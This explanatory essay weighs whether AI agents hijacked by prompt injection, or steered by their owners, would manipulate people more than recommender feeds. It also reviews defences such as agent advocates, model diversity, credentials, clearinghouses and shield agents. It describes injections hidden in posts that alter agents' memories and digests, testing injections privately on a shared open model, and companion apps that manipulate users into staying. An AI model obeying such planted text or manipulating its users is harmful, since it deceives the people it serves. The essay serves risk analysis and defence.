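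Search placement is also a poor stand-in for a reinforcement-learning recommender, which could learn over many visits what to promote to each shopper. But a real advertiser could also match sponsored products to each shopper, and Salvi and colleagues expect this would make the chatbot more persuasive too. So it is hard to say which way a more realistic test would move the break-even.

Choosing a novel is also very different from changing a belief, and the same formula is much less favorable to an attacker when applied to the political experiments. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed shifted political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations among people who had previously used a chronological feed. A single openly persuasive conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36, so an attacker would need to control a third of all agents to match the feed. Eight weeks of covert persuasion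 shifted them by 0.034, so even an attacker who controlled every agent would fall well short. The experiments covered different topics and people, and the conversation's effect may fade faster than the feed's, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Planted text seems unlikely to reach even the 6% level. The earlier illustration, in which hijacks left false entries in agents' memories for a month, gave about 90,000 altered feeds among 10 million users, or 0.9%. It assumed that injections were more common than researchers have found on ordinary web pages.

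### The best case for each answer

One argument that a hijacked agent would be more manipulative is that an attacker can choose any goal, and the agent can write whatever serves that goal for a user who has asked for advice. A recommender trained on engagement changes people only where the change brings more clicks, and it has to work with posts that already exist. Lazar and Cuéllar themselves say that recommenders and similar tools have not proved especially effective at changing people's views.

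One reply is that feeds also use relationships, since they select posts by friends and people the user admires. Their influence therefore isn't limited to the faceless messages that Lazar and Cuéllar consider weak. The comparison is also between an agent with a malicious controller and a recommender without one. But outsiders can exploit recommenders too, for instance with networks of fake accounts, and an owner can deliberately change what a recommender promotes. A hijacked agent might look less exceptional compared with a recommender that someone was trying to abuse.

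The case for the recommender being worse rests on scale. *Lecture II* (2024), another work by Lazar, illustrates this with a thousand people who each have a button. Every button has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning a stranger. Any one press is almost certainly harmless, but if everyone presses, the stranger's chance of drowning is

1 − (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In the same way, many posts that are each unlikely to manipulate a given reader can make it very likely that somebody is manipulated. A recommender can spread such posts to millions of people every day without anyone hijacking it.

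But a larger total effect doesn't make a system more manipulative towards any one person. Talking one user out of their savings may be worse than making a thousand users slightly more irritable, and an attacker can target people whose decisions affect many others. The scale argument also depends on recommenders having real effects. The field experiments mostly found small ones, though they probably didn't test recommenders that had learned to change people over months.

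### Strangers and owners

An agent's owner has much more control over it than a stranger who plants text. The owner can read the user model, measure how people respond and retrain the model to be more persuasive. Defences against injection don't stop the owner, whose instructions arrive through the trusted channel. In the bookshop arithmetic, a company that ran 6% of all agents could match the effect of search placement applied to everyone. A company that ran all of them would shift about 17 times as many choices as search placement, or nearly nine times as many with covert persuasion. The study therefore supports Lazar's worry about the billionaire better than a similar worry about strangers.

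Some owners already use their systems this way. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined companion apps that respond manipulatively when a user says goodbye. In an experiment, these responses led people to send up to 14 times as many messages as neutral farewells did. At least one app, the well-being app Flourish, did not do this, so companies can evidently avoid it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion platforms are developing ways to make money from these interactions, such as limits on dialogue. It argues that the platforms are well placed to exploit people's instinct to repair a relationship after a disagreement.

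Owners can influence political answers too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented the status of Taiwan and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and that an instruction to Grok restricted what it said about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. These reports don't show that users changed their minds. Keeping someone in a chat longer is also much easier than changing a belief.

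The attack that Wang and colleagues call "provider-side" injection comes from an outsider, despite its name. The "provider" is a seller who can edit only the text about its own product, and the company that runs the agent does nothing wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues want to take control away from owners by building "agent advocates", which would act only for their users. An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where no platform could quietly change its instructions. This would block the billionaire's method, but the advocate could still be hijacked by instructions hidden in strangers' posts, which it would still read.

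An attention-guarding agent might even be easier for strangers to hijack. Kapoor and colleagues list security practices among platform companies' advantages, and they think advocates will probably need open-weight models. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, a small open-weight model was much easier to hijack than GPT-5. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that the problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty is far from solved, and that a company that starts by building advocates may later turn them into platform agents.

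### Many separate agents

Spreading users across many independent agents would limit what one attacker could do. Nobody could change all the agents' instructions by buying a single company, and an injection that worked on one model might fail on another. Suppose a popular post would hijack 10,000 agents if they all ran on the same vulnerable model. If ten models each served a tenth of the users and the injection worked on only one, the post would hijack 1,000.

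Independent agents may still share a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to the most capable open models depends on a few companies' decisions. If most of these agents ran on the same open model, an attacker could download it, test injections on it privately and publish only the one that worked.

Separate agents would also make abuse harder to detect. A platform can observe posts and reactions across its whole network. *Lecture II* argues that platforms should use this view to filter posts that do serious harm only in combination, because banning each author would be disproportionate to what that person did. Nobody would have such a view across private agents. If an injection slightly altered a thousand people's digests, the privacy that protected them from a platform would also hide the attack, because each person would see only their own digest.

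Kapoor and colleagues propose two kinds of infrastructure to deal with this. Credentials would identify an agent's underlying model, its tools and someone accountable for it. Clearinghouses would handle transactions between agents and check that the agents don't manipulate or inject prompts into one another. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But an agent reading a public post isn't making a transaction with anyone, so an injection in that post might never pass through a clearinghouse.

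Lazar and Cuéllar suggest giving people a second agent, a shield, that would privately monitor their conversations with AI companions and warn them about anything suspicious. For an attention-guarding agent, the shield could compare each digest with the original posts, which few users would do themselves. But it would then read the same injected text and could be hijacked too, so it should at least run on a different model.
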